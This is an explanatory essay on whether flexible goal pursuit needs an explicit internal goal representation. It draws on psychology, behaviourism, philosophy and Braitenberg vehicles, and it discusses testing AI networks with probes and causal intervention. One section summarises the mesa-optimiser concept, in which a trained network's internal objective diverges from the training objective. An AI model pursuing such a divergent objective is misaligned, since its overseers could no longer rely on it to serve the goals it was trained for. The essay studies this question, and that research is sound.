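# Whether flexible goal pursuit requires an internal goal representation, and how to test AI systems for goals

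## What it means to pursue a goal flexibly and to represent it

Goal pursuit is behaviour that tends towards a particular outcome. People, many animals and some machines reach the same outcome by different means, and when one fails they try another. One explanation is that they have an internal state that represents the outcome and guides their behaviour. Some researchers argue that flexible pursuit can instead arise from the organisation of a whole system, without any part of it representing the goal. On another view, whether a system has a goal depends only on how well attributing that goal to it predicts its behaviour. The dispute comes from psychology, biology and philosophy, but it also matters for AI, where people want to know whether a system that appears to pursue an outcome would keep pursuing it in unfamiliar conditions.

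### Fixed ends and varying means

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James contrasted iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card and never travel round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he soon climbs it or finds another way past. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, whereas a frog in the same position explores, swims back down and comes out round the rim. Romeo and the frog keep the same end and vary the path to it, while the filings and bubbles follow one path and arrive only by luck.

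*Equifinality* means reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different means. *Persistence* means continuing or resuming the pursuit of an outcome after delay, interruption or failure. *Flexibility* means switching to other suitable means, including unpractised ones, when circumstances change. Romeo has all three. The filings have a crude persistence, since they press on the card for as long as the magnet stays there, but they can't change their means. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl has equifinality, since it always comes to rest at the bottom, but it can't change its means either.

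In the twentieth century, some philosophers of biology tried to define goal-directedness by outward signs like these. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews a well-known attempt by Ernest Nagel, who required "plasticity" (roughly, equifinality) and persistence despite disturbance. The marble would have counted as goal-directed under this definition, so Nagel had to add a condition excluding processes that follow from simple physical law. Okasha thinks all versions of the approach have failed. The same behaviour usually fits several different goals, and a process can have a goal that it never reaches, as when a salmon heads for the stream where it hatched after that stream has dried up.

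James attributed the difference between Romeo and the filings to something inside Romeo. He wrote that in an intelligent agent "the idea of the yet unrealized end" helps to determine the action, and he took the choice of means to an end as the mark of a mind. The inference from flexible behaviour to an inner idea is disputed, and some of the experiments James reported cast doubt on it. If an experimenter drops acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres would often escape from under a glass bell by swimming down and round its rim, as an intact frog does. Several writers of the time took such results as signs of purpose or intelligence in the spinal cord and the lower brain, a conclusion that James left open.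 A sceptic can conclude from the same results that some switching between means needs no idea of the end.

Detours can also be misleading evidence of flexible goal pursuit. *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders, will go round an obstacle to reach its prey even when the route takes the prey out of sight, and it scans the terrain first, as if planning. Okasha, drawing on work by Louise Barrett, reports that experiments traced this behaviour to a rule of thumb in which the spider chooses its direction at each moment depending on whether it sees horizontal lines. An animal that relies on such a rule should take the wrong route wherever the lines lead away from the prey. *Goal-like behaviour* is behaviour that looks directed at an outcome in familiar conditions but does not follow that outcome when conditions change. It may look just like flexible pursuit for as long as an observer watches it in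 familiar conditions.

### Awareness, representation and explicitness

Disputes about goals often mix up whether an agent is conscious of its goal, whether anything inside the agent represents the goal, and whether that representation is explicit. An agent can represent a goal without being conscious of it, and the representation can be implicit.

A *goal representation* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and helps select the actions that bring it about. A reliable connection is not enough for one thing to represent another, since fire reliably causes smoke but smoke does not represent fire. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) adopts the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, in which a state represents something only if it also has the function of carrying information about it. That function may come from evolution, learning or design. Goals complicate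 this because the outcome lies in the future and cannot cause the state that stands for it. The state is instead connected to the outcome by its role in choosing actions.

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky makes a similar demand in *Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind*. He considers Builder, a simple agent that keeps stacking blocks, and asks how it differs from a rolling ball. Builder persists, but Minsky would not agree that it wants a tower unless it contains "something like an image or a description of a tower".

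The definition doesn't require awareness. A car's cruise control holds an electrical signal for the desired speed, compares it with the measured speed and adjusts the fuel, but nobody supposes it is conscious. In people, most of the information that the visual system processes can never become conscious, according to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005). Steiner distinguishes representations in a system from representations for the system, meaning those that the person can know about. Okasha notes that cognitive scientists routinely attribute representations to parts of an organism, and that these could include representations of goals.

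Even if goals can guide people without their awareness, they may not do so often. James observed that walking, buttoning and piano playing may start as deliberate acts and become so automatic that people do them while thinking about something else. Such a habit could persist because a goal representation still guides it outside awareness, or because practice has tied the movements to the situation and the goal representation no longer plays a part. In goal priming, experimenters try to demonstrate unconscious guidance by exposing people to cues meant to activate a goal without their noticing the influence. In outcome devaluation, experimenters make an outcome worthless after someone has learned an action for it, then check whether the action still depends on the outcome.

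### McFarland's three kinds of system and the thermostat

In his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, the ethologist David McFarland sorted systems by the role a goal plays in them. The blog post *Goal attaining systems* (2011) summarises his scheme. A goal-achieving system registers when it has reached the goal state, as a doorbell buzzer does when someone presses the button. A goal-seeking system moves towards the goal state without registering that there is a goal, like the marble in the bowl. A goal-directed system represents the goal state and uses feedback to bring it about. The standard example is a thermostat. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2011) reserves "goal-directed" in much the same way, and calls behaviour merely "goal-oriented" if it serves an end that the agent does not represent.

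Which animals belong in which class is a separate question, and McFarland was sceptical about it. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, he questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour. Okasha reports that McFarland extended this doubt to human action, apparently because he did not believe in mental representations.

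In the thermostat, the goal is a separate part of the system. The device stores a set point s, say 18 °C, measures the room temperature T, and runs the heating while T < s. Turning the dial to 22 °C changes only s. The same sensor, comparison and boiler then work toward the new target, even if the device has never reached it before. The marble has no separate set point, so to make it settle somewhere else, someone would have to move or reshape the bowl, which is the whole mechanism.

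The thermostat still lacks Romeo's flexibility. If the boiler breaks down, it keeps signalling for heat, much as the filings keep pressing against the card, and it will never close a window or light a fire. A separable goal is therefore not enough for flexibility. A system also needs alternative means and some way of picking those that lead to the goal. The harder question is whether a system can be flexible without a separable goal.

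### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation, and Spitzer explains the distinction with examples. A representation is explicit when the system physically stores it and can interpret and use it, like an entry in a lookup table. It is implicit when it follows logically from explicit ones. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never drawn the conclusion. Dennett illustrates tacit representation with a pocket calculator, which returns 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up any rule because engineers designed its circuits to conform to arithmetic. The calculator explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but not the truths of arithmetic.

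The same distinctions apply to goals. A traveller who intends to be in Leeds by noon and believes that only the nine o'clock train arrives in time has an explicit goal of reaching Leeds and, in Dennett's sense, an implicit goal of catching that train. A robot vacuum cleaner may have a clean floor as a tacit goal. *System and agents*, a University of Oxford teaching text, describes such a robot, whose designers arranged simple actions so that the room ends up clean, but whose program contains no concept of a target. Confusingly, *implicit goal* usually refers to the robot's kind of goal, not the traveller's. In this usage, it is an outcome that a system tends to reach because of its whole organisation, though no part of the system represents that outcome.

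Spitzer argues that tacit representations should count as representations, since the calculator's circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic and have the function of doing so. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots with no central representation of the world, declined to call anything in them a representation. Much of this disagreement is about terminology. If tacit goals count, almost anything that evolved or was designed to reach an outcome reliably also represents that outcome. The claim that flexible pursuit requires a representation is then true but nearly trivial, and it becomes substantial only if it is limited to explicit goals.

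An explicit goal need not be stored in one place. Steiner distinguishes local storage, where each content has its own physical vehicle, from storage spread over many neurons, and from superposition, where the same neurons help store several contents at once. Steiner warns against equating explicitness with any one of these. As a working test, a goal representation is *explicit*, or separable, if an experimenter can locate it and change it on its own, so that the system pursues a new outcome while its skills and beliefs stay the same.

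Suppose a delivery robot has a street map, drives well and is on its way to the hospital. If altering one internal state sends it to the library by a sensible route, without changing its map or its driving, the robot represented its destination explicitly. If it needs retraining to reach the library, or if the alteration impairs its driving, the test has found no separable goal. A machine with a three-way switch could pass a careless version of the test, because each position might trigger its own separately learned routine. The test should therefore include some new outcomes for which the system has no learned routine.

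*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a forum post about AI, requires both an explicit goal and an explicit process that optimises it. The thermostat's comparison of T with s is a rudimentary process of that kind.

### Terms from AI research

A *policy* is the rule, learned or programmed, that an agent uses to choose actions in each situation. The vacuum cleaner's policy might be to drive forward and turn when it hits something. In a trained neural network, the policy is spread over a great many numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand, so inspecting them does not readily show whether the network contains a goal.

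*Reward* is a score that a training procedure gives to an agent's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the procedure adjusts the policy so that behaviour which scored well becomes more likely. The finished agent may contain no representation of the score or of the outcome that the designers meant to encourage. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) objects on related grounds to theories of learning based on the brain chemical dopamine. It argues that these theories leave out the central role of goals, because they describe an organism that only reacts to rewards and punishments and whose behaviour essentially reflects the sum of that history.

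A *world model* is internal information about what will happen if the agent takes a given action. An agent can use it to compare actions by their predicted results before trying them. Researchers call learning model-based when it relies on such predictions and model-free when it strengthens or weakens actions directly from past reward. A world model is not a goal, because it doesn't specify which result the agent should pursue.

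A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A *language-model agent* is a language model running in a loop with tools such as a web browser or code editor. The model takes in an instruction, produces an action, receives the result as more text and continues until the task ends. The instruction resembles the thermostat's dial in that anyone can change it, but this does not show that anything inside the network works as a set point.

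A network's *internal activity* is the set of numbers its units compute while processing an input. The activity differs from one input to the next, whereas the weights normally stay the same after training.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a neural network's internal activity, such as which of several objects an agent is heading for. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use *causal intervention*, in which they change the internal activity and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

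### The strong and the weak form of the claim

The strong claim is that flexibility is impossible without an explicit goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a similar claim with the motto "No intentional causation without explicit representation". Steiner explains that Fodor applied the motto to thoughts that are active and causing behaviour at the time, and allowed that the rules for processing those thoughts could be hardwired. Brooks took the opposite view, writing in a passage Spitzer quotes that "there need be no explicit representation" of the world or of a system's intentions for the system to behave intelligently. The strong claim would be false if even one system without a separable goal turned to suitable, unpractised means when circumstances changed. Such a case is hard to establish, because an experimenter who fails to find a separable goal may have looked in the wrong place.

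The weak form is that an explicit goal is the usual way to get flexibility, or the way that takes the fewest resources. This is compatible with Okasha's view that animals produce some of their goal-directed behaviour by comparing an inner representation of the goal with the actual state and acting on the difference, and produce some of it in other ways. A few counterexamples would not refute the weak form, since it is a claim about what is usual or most efficient. To test it, researchers would compare about equally flexible systems with and without separable goals, and measure how much training, memory or machinery each needed.

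## The view that flexible pursuit requires a goal representation

In psychology, the case for goal representations grew out of a dispute with behaviourism, which explained behaviour by the environment and past rewards. Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain in *Motivation* that when behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner called food the goal of a hungry animal in a maze, they meant that food strongly affects the animal's behaviour and that a researcher had chosen to describe the running in relation to food. The animal did not need an internal representation of food for this description to apply.

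Cognitive psychologists, among them Albert Bandura and Walter Mischel, later treated goals as internal states. This let researchers distinguish a goal's content from the responses that serve it, and ask whether a goal could become active without the person's awareness, as John Bargh suggested in his 1990 "auto-motive" model.

### The argument in four steps

Research on nonconscious motivation supplies an argument with four steps:

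1. Fixed rules that tie a response to a stimulus cannot produce new means to the same end.
2. When people change their means and keep their end, something must stay constant.
3. The constant is a stored representation of the outcome.
4. Like other stored concepts, this representation can become active without awareness.

If all four are true, people can pursue an outcome flexibly without knowing that they are pursuing it.

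In *The Unconscious Will*, Custers and Aarts (2010) give the example of a fixed rule to smash an alarm clock when it beeps. The rule works as long as the clock is within reach. Someone who wants quiet can also unplug the clock, bury it under a pillow or shout to a flatmate, perhaps for the first time. They think much human behaviour makes sense only if people have goals in mind, and they credit cognitive scientists with the proposal that flexibility comes from our capacity "to build and store mental representations of goals".

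The second step relies on the distinction between a goal's content and the responses that serve it. A student who wants to pass Monday's exam can revise alone, borrow notes or ask a teacher for help. These actions have little in common apart from the exam. On this view, the student's representation of passing connects them.

The fourth step came from research on how people store social information. By about 1990, social psychologists had begun to assume that people store goals much as they store concepts of roles, groups and types of behaviour. Cues can activate such concepts without people noticing, and Bargh reasoned that cues could activate goals too. Bargh and colleagues imagine a student who comes home on a Friday and walks past a picture of her father, her role model for doing well at school. Without conscious thought, she takes out her notebook and starts to study. They conclude that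 people pursue goals activated this way much as they pursue goals they set deliberately.

### Custers and Aarts's mechanism

According to Custers and Aarts, in most models of goal pursuit a person thinks of a possible outcome, considers whether the necessary actions and resources are available, and assesses how much the outcome is worth. Most theorists had assumed that the last two require consciousness, but Custers and Aarts propose an unconscious process for each.

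The first process prepares an action. People who repeatedly lift a cup come to associate the muscle contractions with the sight and feel of a lifted cup. The association also works in reverse, so thinking of the lifted cup prepares the contractions. Psychologists call this the ideomotor principle, and Hommel's *GOALIATH* traces it to nineteenth-century theorists including Lotze, Harless and William James.

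The second process assigns value. If an outcome has been paired with good experiences, its representation carries what Custers and Aarts call a positive affective tag. Activating the representation also activates the tag, which acts as a reward signal. The person then works toward the outcome and persists unless a more rewarding goal replaces it. The tag may come from long experience, such as having been happy when earning money, or it may form immediately, as when a child watches his mother smile while she eats homemade cookies.

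An active outcome representation alone does little more than make the matching action easier to start. When a reward signal accompanies it, the person also persists and can depart from routine. Custers and Aarts support this distinction with priming experiments, though other laboratories have not always replicated results of this kind.

The mechanism explains persistence better than it explains how people find new means. An ideomotor association can only call up an action that the person has already connected with the outcome. If every such action is blocked, the reward signal motivates effort but doesn't identify an alternative. Custers and Aarts offer as evidence of flexibility an experiment in which young people primed with words about socialising worked faster at a computer-mouse task, because finishing early might leave time for a lottery for party tickets. The participants were using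 a familiar skill for a new purpose, but the experimenters had told them how the task could lead to the tickets, so they did not have to discover the connection. A person also needs a world model to find unpractised means without such help. Custers and Aarts write that how unconscious goals flexibly control behaviour "remains a challenge for future research".

### Goals as partly autonomous causes

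Huang and Bargh (2014) argue in *The Selfish Goal* that goals drive a person's behaviour, sometimes in contradictory directions. An active goal, conscious or not, changes how the person processes information and which actions seem available. These changes favour the goal's end state, even when this harms the person's overall interests. "Selfish" is a metaphor modelled on the selfish gene. For example, someone may want both to save money and to impress colleagues. At a restaurant with those colleagues, the goal of impressing them may become active, so the person orders expensive wine and regrets it at home. On their theory, no central self had to weigh the two goals and choose between them.

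The theory predicts that people will be less consistent across situations than they would be if a single set of preferences governed everything they did. But inconsistency is weak evidence for goal representations, because habits triggered by different situations would also produce it. It would be stronger evidence if someone found varied and unpractised ways to pursue a goal while it was active.

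In *Unconscious Goals*, Bence Nanay points out that Huang and Bargh's definition of a goal is ambiguous. It can refer to a specific goal, which is the end state of the particular action someone is about to perform, or to an unspecific one. When a thirsty person reaches for a glass, the specific goal might be to have a hand around that glass, and the unspecific goal to have had a drink. If the glass is empty and the person goes to the tap, only the specific goal has changed. The argument from flexibility therefore needs unspecific goals. But an unspecific goal does not pick out any movement, so a theory that relies on it must also explain how the goal of having a drink leads someone to go to the tap. Nanay warns that the analogy between goals and genes could do harm here.

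In *Are there really autonomous “unconscious” goals that drive behavior?*, Srinivasan (2014) questions whether unconscious goals are autonomous. Srinivasan treats a person as a hierarchy of nested control loops, with conscious intentions at the higher levels. For instance, the loop that adjusts a driver's steering runs without attention, but it serves the decision to drive to work. A low-level goal could therefore be unconscious and still depend on a higher-level one. If so, an experiment showing that people pursue a goal without awareness does not by itself show that the goal operates independently.

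Another commentary, *Massively representational minds are not always driven by goals, conscious or otherwise*, urges psychologists to look beyond representations of desired end states. A mind may have many representations, few of which stand for an outcome the person wants. A cook following an unfamiliar recipe line by line represents the current step, the ingredients and the state of the pan, but may have no clear idea of the finished dish. The cook can still cope with a missing ingredient if the recipe lists a substitute. The third step of the argument could therefore be half right. Some representation may guide the behaviour and stay constant throughout, but it may represent a procedure or a situation rather than an outcome.

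### A special state or a special use

Researchers who accept goal representations disagree about what makes a representation a goal. Castelfranchi (2016), in *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge*, argues that beliefs and goals are the same kind of representation put to different uses. The same visual image can serve as a belief about how things are now or as a goal for how they should be. His main reason is that agents must be able to recognise when they have succeeded, which requires a representation of the present that they can compare with the representation of the goal. In a thermostat, 20 °C can be a reading or a set point, and the device can compare the two because both are temperatures.

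Other researchers think a goal involves more than representing an outcome. The psychologists Elliot and Fryer, quoted by Ramnerö and Törneke (whose own objection comes below), define a goal as a representation of a future object that the organism "is committed to approach or avoid", which makes commitment part of the goal. *Seven principles of goal activation* (Förster, Liberman and Friedman, 2007) sets out to distinguish the priming of goals from the priming of other mental contents, which makes sense only if active goals behave differently from active concepts. Huang and Bargh also belong in this group because they treat goals as autonomous motivational structures. Custers and Aarts fall in between, since in their theory an ordinary outcome representation motivates people once it is associated with reward.

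If Castelfranchi is right, damage to someone's representation of an outcome should impair both recognising the outcome and pursuing it. Activating the representation should not be enough to start pursuit, because something must also use it as a goal. An experimenter would redirect the agent by changing whether the representation of the library or the hospital was used as the goal, without altering either representation. If goals are instead a distinct kind of state, it should sometimes be possible to lose one ability without the other. An injury might stop someone pursuing an outcome without affecting their knowledge of it, or an experimenter might find one state for "the library as a place" and another for "the library as a destination".

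Differences over time are harder to interpret. If goals are a distinct kind of state, an unfulfilled goal should stay active and a fulfilled one should fade, whereas a concept activated by a word should fade in either case. Castelfranchi could accept this pattern but explain it by the representation's role, saying that a representation stays active while it is in use. Evidence about shared content would therefore distinguish the two views better than evidence about how long an activated goal lasts.

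Castelfranchi also thinks that psychologists attribute goals too freely. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022), Castelfranchi calls it a frequent mistake to explain any clearly purposeful behaviour by conscious or unconscious intentions, and he cites priming research by Bargh, Gollwitzer and others as an example. Some behaviour serves an end that nothing in the person represents, because its effects have reinforced it. Other behaviour comes from what he calls an anticipatory classifier, which has this form:

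condition → action + expected result

A driver who brakes out of habit expects the car to slow down, and so represents the result of braking. But the situation has already triggered the action, and the expectation serves only to check whether it worked. In goal-driven behaviour, the person represents the goal before selecting an action. They compare it with the present state of the world and, if the two differ, look for an action that would reduce the difference.

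The distinction matters when an automatic response no longer fits the situation. In Castelfranchi's example, a learner driver stops at a red light deliberately, while an experienced driver does so automatically. If an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind, the experienced driver has to form an intention and make a real decision. An anticipatory classifier represents an outcome but has no means of finding an alternative action. Evidence that people represent the results of their actions is therefore not enough to show that they have goal representations, because a goal representation must also help to select the action.

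### The objection that a future state does not exist

A more basic objection is that outcomes cannot be represented before they happen. In *On Having a Goal*, Ramnerö and Törneke (2014), who write in Skinner's tradition of behaviour analysis, point out that the future by definition has no objective features. A perception of a tree can represent the tree because the tree exists, but the outcome of an action does not exist yet. They ask, "If goals are representations, what do they *re-present*?"

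They add that people call some goals realistic and others unrealistic, as if they could compare a goal with something. But they have nothing in the future to compare it with, and perhaps nothing in the past. World peace, for example, has no precedent, yet hoping for it may inspire people to do great things.

Skinner avoided the problem by translating statements about goals into statements about the past. On one of his translations, "I am looking for my glasses" means that the speaker has found their glasses in the past by behaving this way. Ramnerö and Törneke see the weakness of this approach too. No one's past behavior has been rewarded with world peace, so a theory that refers only to past consequences also has trouble explaining how people can pursue it.

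Defenders of goal representations can reply that a representation can specify something that does not exist. An architect's drawing specifies a house before anyone has built it, and the builders use it to decide what to do and to check the finished house. The drawing exists before the builders act, so no future event has to cause their actions. Beliefs and goals differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is at fault if it does not match the world, whereas an unfulfilled goal gives the agent a reason to change the world. The agent can judge whether a goal is realistic from present evidence about the available means.

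This reply removes the logical difficulty but doesn't explain why a state specifies one outcome rather than another. Saying that a goal stands for whatever outcome its actions tend to produce makes the explanation circular. If the only evidence that someone has a library goal is that they keep ending up at the library, the goal cannot explain why they end up there. Hommel makes a related objection, that ordinary explanations by goals are circular.

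Castelfranchi's view offers one way to avoid the circle. If goals and beliefs use the same representation, it can get its content from past encounters with libraries, independently of the trips it later causes. New combinations of familiar concepts could specify outcomes that nobody has experienced, including world peace. Researchers can also avoid the circle experimentally, by identifying the state in one set of situations, changing it, and predicting where the agent will go in another set.

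### Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser

Much AI safety research on learned goals starts from a definition by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They observed that training is a search for weights that score well, and asked whether the trained network might also carry out a search. On their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. They called a trained network of this kind a mesa-optimiser, and worried that its objective could differ from the one used in training.

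Whether a system meets the definition depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. The cap's designer may have compared several shapes before choosing one, which would make the designer an optimiser.

The two parts of the definition correspond to parts of the psychologists' argument, with the objective staying constant while the search supplies different means. The search fills a gap in Custers and Aarts's mechanism, which explains why a person would try hard but not how they would find an untried route. An objective can also be broader than a desired end state. For example, a delivery planner that scores routes by fuel consumption has an objective, but no single end state would satisfy it.

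The psychologists infer a goal representation from flexible behaviour, whereas Hubinger and colleagues include an explicit objective in their definition of "optimiser". That definition alone cannot show that flexible systems must have explicit objectives, because a network without one could still behave flexibly and would not count as an optimiser.

### Which steps support the strong claim

The first step of the argument rules out only simple alternatives to an explicit goal. A list of responses to particular stimuli will fail in a situation not on the list. But a rule can apply to a general feature of situations, as the jumping spider's rule about horizontal lines does, and so produce new paths in places the animal has never visited. A trained neural network also gives outputs for inputs it has never received. To support the strong claim, the first step would have to rule out every policy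 that lacks an explicit goal, however well it generalises.

The second step is that if behaviour keeps converging on one outcome, something must explain the convergence. This is close to a truism and is consistent with all three views. For the marble, the explanation is the shape of the bowl. For an animal, it could be a scent that persists in the environment, or a set of habits that the same reward has shaped.

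The strong claim therefore depends mainly on the third step, the inference from "something stays constant" to "a representation of the outcome stays constant". This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how much worse the alternative explanations are. Custers and Aarts report it as a proposal by cognitive scientists, and most of their review is about a different question, whether goals can operate without awareness.

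The fourth step also doesn't help establish that flexible pursuit needs a goal representation. Conscious pursuit might still require one even if unconscious priming were impossible. If priming works, the cue may have activated an action or a general concept instead of a goal. Even clear evidence of goal priming would show only that people have goal representations, and a system built differently might pursue goals flexibly without them.

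There is a better case for the weak claim, that explicit goals are the usual or most efficient way to get flexibility. For example, a courier in a town with 100 addresses needs only 99 rules to reach the depot from anywhere, one for each other address, saying which way to go next. These rules give equifinality although none of them represents the depot. The courier would need 99 rules for each of 100 destinations, or 9,900 in all, to reach any address from any other, and a closed street would make many of them useless. A courier with a street map, a way of searching it and a note of the destination that can be changed can make every trip and get around the closure.

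The courier relies mostly on the map and the search to find a detour. If the courier only ever goes to the depot, that destination could be built into the search, with no separate note to change. The economic argument for a separable goal is therefore strongest for agents that pursue many different ends with the same knowledge and skills, and weaker for an agent with one permanent end, however many routes it uses.

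Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that training methods tend to favour simpler solutions, and that a compact search with an objective may be simpler than a separate response for every situation. Such a search may also work better in situations that did not occur in training. This is a reason to expect explicit objectives in networks trained on varied tasks, but not a guarantee, since a network might find a compact set of general rules that does nearly as well.

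## The view that no separate goal representation is needed

Opponents of the strong claim often begin with machines so simple that anyone can check what is inside them. In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary robots made of sensors, motors and wires. He deliberately used psychological terms for their behaviour, calling one vehicle aggressive and another a coward. Smart's *Planet Braitenberg* (2020) treats the vehicles as thought experiments about how much behaviour can come from a simple control system with well-placed sensors.

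### A vehicle that steers towards a lamp

The "aggressive" vehicle has a light sensor on each side of its front and a motor for each rear wheel. The left sensor drives the right motor, the right sensor drives the left motor, and more light makes a motor run faster. If L and R are the readings of the left and right sensors and k is a constant, then:

left wheel speed = kR, right wheel speed = kL

When the lamp is to the left, L is larger than R, so the right wheel runs faster and the vehicle turns left. As it turns, the two readings get closer together. Once they are equal, the vehicle is facing the lamp and drives straight at it.

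A little geometry shows how reliable this is. Suppose that brightness falls with the square of distance, that the sensors pick up light from every direction, and that they are as far apart as the wheels. Let d be the distance to the lamp and θ the angle between the vehicle's heading and the lamp. For a vehicle that is small compared with d, the difference in wheel speeds produces a turn of radius

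r = d / (2 sin θ)

This is the radius of the circle that touches the vehicle's line of travel and passes through the lamp, so the vehicle follows an arc that ends at the lamp. If it starts 4 metres away with the lamp 30° to its left, it travels about 4.2 metres along a circle of radius 4 metres. If the lamp is 150° to its left, almost behind it, the vehicle travels about 21 metres the long way round a circle of the same size. It fails to turn towards the lamp only when it faces directly away, because the readings are then equal, and even then a slight bump would start the turn.

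The vehicle therefore has equifinality. It also has some persistence, because it turns back towards the lamp if someone pushes it off course. Yet no part of it stands for reaching the lamp. The sensors register the current light level, and the wires pass this on to the motors. Uncrossing the wires makes the vehicle turn away from the lamp, but no arrangement of the wires would send it to an unlit corner of the room.

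If a U-shaped glass screen stands between the vehicle and the lamp, with its open end towards the vehicle, the vehicle drives into the U and pushes against the glass. To get round the screen, it would first have to move away from the lamp. But light still comes through the glass, so whenever the vehicle turns aside, the difference between its sensor readings turns it back. It stays stuck, like James's bubbles under the jar.

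Engineers can add more wiring. *Temporal changes in stimulus perception improve bio-inspired source seeking* (2019) describes a robot that approached a light using one Braitenberg circuit and avoided obstacles using another that took input from infrared sensors. Such a robot could get round a small box, but in a deep enough pocket it would turn back towards the light each time it cleared the wall. A designer could fix that too, perhaps with a timer that keeps the robot moving away for a minute after a collision. Each addition would let the robot reach the lamp in more conditions without giving it a representation of the lamp.

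The vehicle is a working example, which is enough to prove that equifinality doesn't require a goal representation. The marble in the bowl already suggested this, but a critic could dismiss the marble as simple physics, whereas the vehicle senses and steers as an animal does. The vehicle isn't a counterexample to the strong claim, because that claim is about flexibility and the vehicle has only one means of reaching the lamp. The additions to the vehicle don't settle how far a designer could get by adding more circuits. Anyone who accepts the strong claim has to explain why no collection of circuits, however large, would ever produce suitable new means.

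### Skinner's translation of goals into history

Skinner applied a similar approach to people. When someone opens drawers and lifts magazines, an observer may say that the person is looking for their glasses. Skinner held that this adds an inference about the causes of the behaviour without describing the behaviour any further. Besides the translation into past successes, Ramnerö and Törneke quote two other translations he gave of "I am looking for my glasses". One is that the speaker has lost the glasses, and the other is that the speaker will stop when they turn up. He regarded talk of goals as shorthand for such statements.

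The translation relies on reinforcement. Lifting magazines and opening drawers has sometimes led to finding the glasses, which made the same actions more likely the next time the glasses were missing. Past discoveries cause the present search, so the explanation does not need a future event or an inner picture of one.

Skinner illustrated this with a pigeon that had learned to peck a spot on the wall of its box for food. When an experimenter removes the spot, the bird keeps returning to the place, cocking its eye and sometimes pecking weakly. It seems to be looking for the spot. On Skinner's account, the sight of the spot had so often come before food that it became rewarding in itself, and this strengthened the movements that brought it into view. Those movements continue for a while after the spot has gone. The account explains the persistence well, and also predicts that it will fade if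 the movements are never rewarded again.

Skinner's theory has more difficulty explaining how people use means they have never practised. Skinner said that reinforcement strengthens a whole class of responses, not just one movement, so a person who has found glasses under magazines may also look under a newspaper. But suppose the person, for the first time, asks a child to look behind the sofa. This request resembles lifting a magazine only in that both might lead to the glasses. If the class consists of whatever might lead to the glasses, the theory has to explain how the person identifies new members of the class, and a representation of the glasses would be one way to do that.

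The objection that people can pursue outcomes nobody has experienced, which Ramnerö and Törneke illustrated with world peace, also applies to private ambitions. Someone may resolve to live to a hundred, even though reaching that age has never followed anything they have done. Other behaviour analysts have tried to treat a stated goal as a signal. If the words "finish ten units" regularly accompany rewarded work, hearing them makes the work more likely. Ramnerö and Törneke object that a random word could have the same effect, and that few people would call the resulting behaviour goal-directed.

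Their own answer relies on research into language. In *rule-governed behaviour*, a person follows a verbal description of what leads to what, without first experiencing the consequences. For example, people who have learned that good advice is worth following may save for a pension they have never drawn. In *derived relational responding*, a person responds to one thing based on its relation to another, without being trained directly on that relation. A child who knows that a dime is worth more than a nickel, and hears that a new coin is worth more than a dime, will choose the new coin over a nickel. People could put together a description of an unprecedented outcome in the same way.

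The behaviour analysts' account extends Skinner's approach to goals such as world peace, but brings that approach closer to the view he opposed. A sentence or thought that specifies an outcome and helps to select actions fits the definition of a goal representation, whatever history produced it. The account would then explain where goal representations come from. Because it relies on language, it cannot explain how an animal takes a new route to food.

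### Hommel's GOALIATH theory

The psychologist Bernhard Hommel shares some of Skinner's suspicion of goals but gives internal processes a larger role in explaining behaviour. In *GOALIATH*, he argues that explanations by goals are circular. A researcher sees behaviour that can be interpreted as pursuing an outcome, infers that the person has a corresponding inner goal, and then uses that goal to explain the behaviour.

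Hommel compares this with a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. Viewers described the shapes as characters with motives. Similarly, saying that a hand is trying to grasp a cup is much shorter than listing the positions of the fingers, but this only makes the description convenient for the observer. We need evidence to determine whether anything in the agent corresponds to it. Hommel takes Braitenberg's vehicles to show that a system with nothing that deserves to be called a goal could produce behaviour that observers call goal-directed.

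Hommel does not think that people are like the vehicles, however. People start an action faster when its expected effect matches it, for instance when a left key press will produce something on the left. Before making a movement that they have learned will bring up a picture of a face or a house, they show activity in brain areas that process faces or houses respectively. Hommel admits that this activity might not help to cause the movement. But people also often correct a wrong key press at once and respond more slowly on the next trial, which would be hard to explain if they had no record of what the action should have achieved. They also act differently in identical surroundings depending on, for example, whether they are hungry, whereas the simpler vehicles would always respond in the same way. He therefore rejects the view that goal-directed behaviour emerges purely from the agent's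 hardware and circumstances.

Hommel tries to explain these findings with as few new assumptions as possible. He starts from ideomotor learning, which Custers and Aarts also rely on. In this kind of learning, a movement becomes linked to codes for its effects. Hommel calls the linked record an *event file*, and it may also include the situation, how easy the action was and whether it turned out well.

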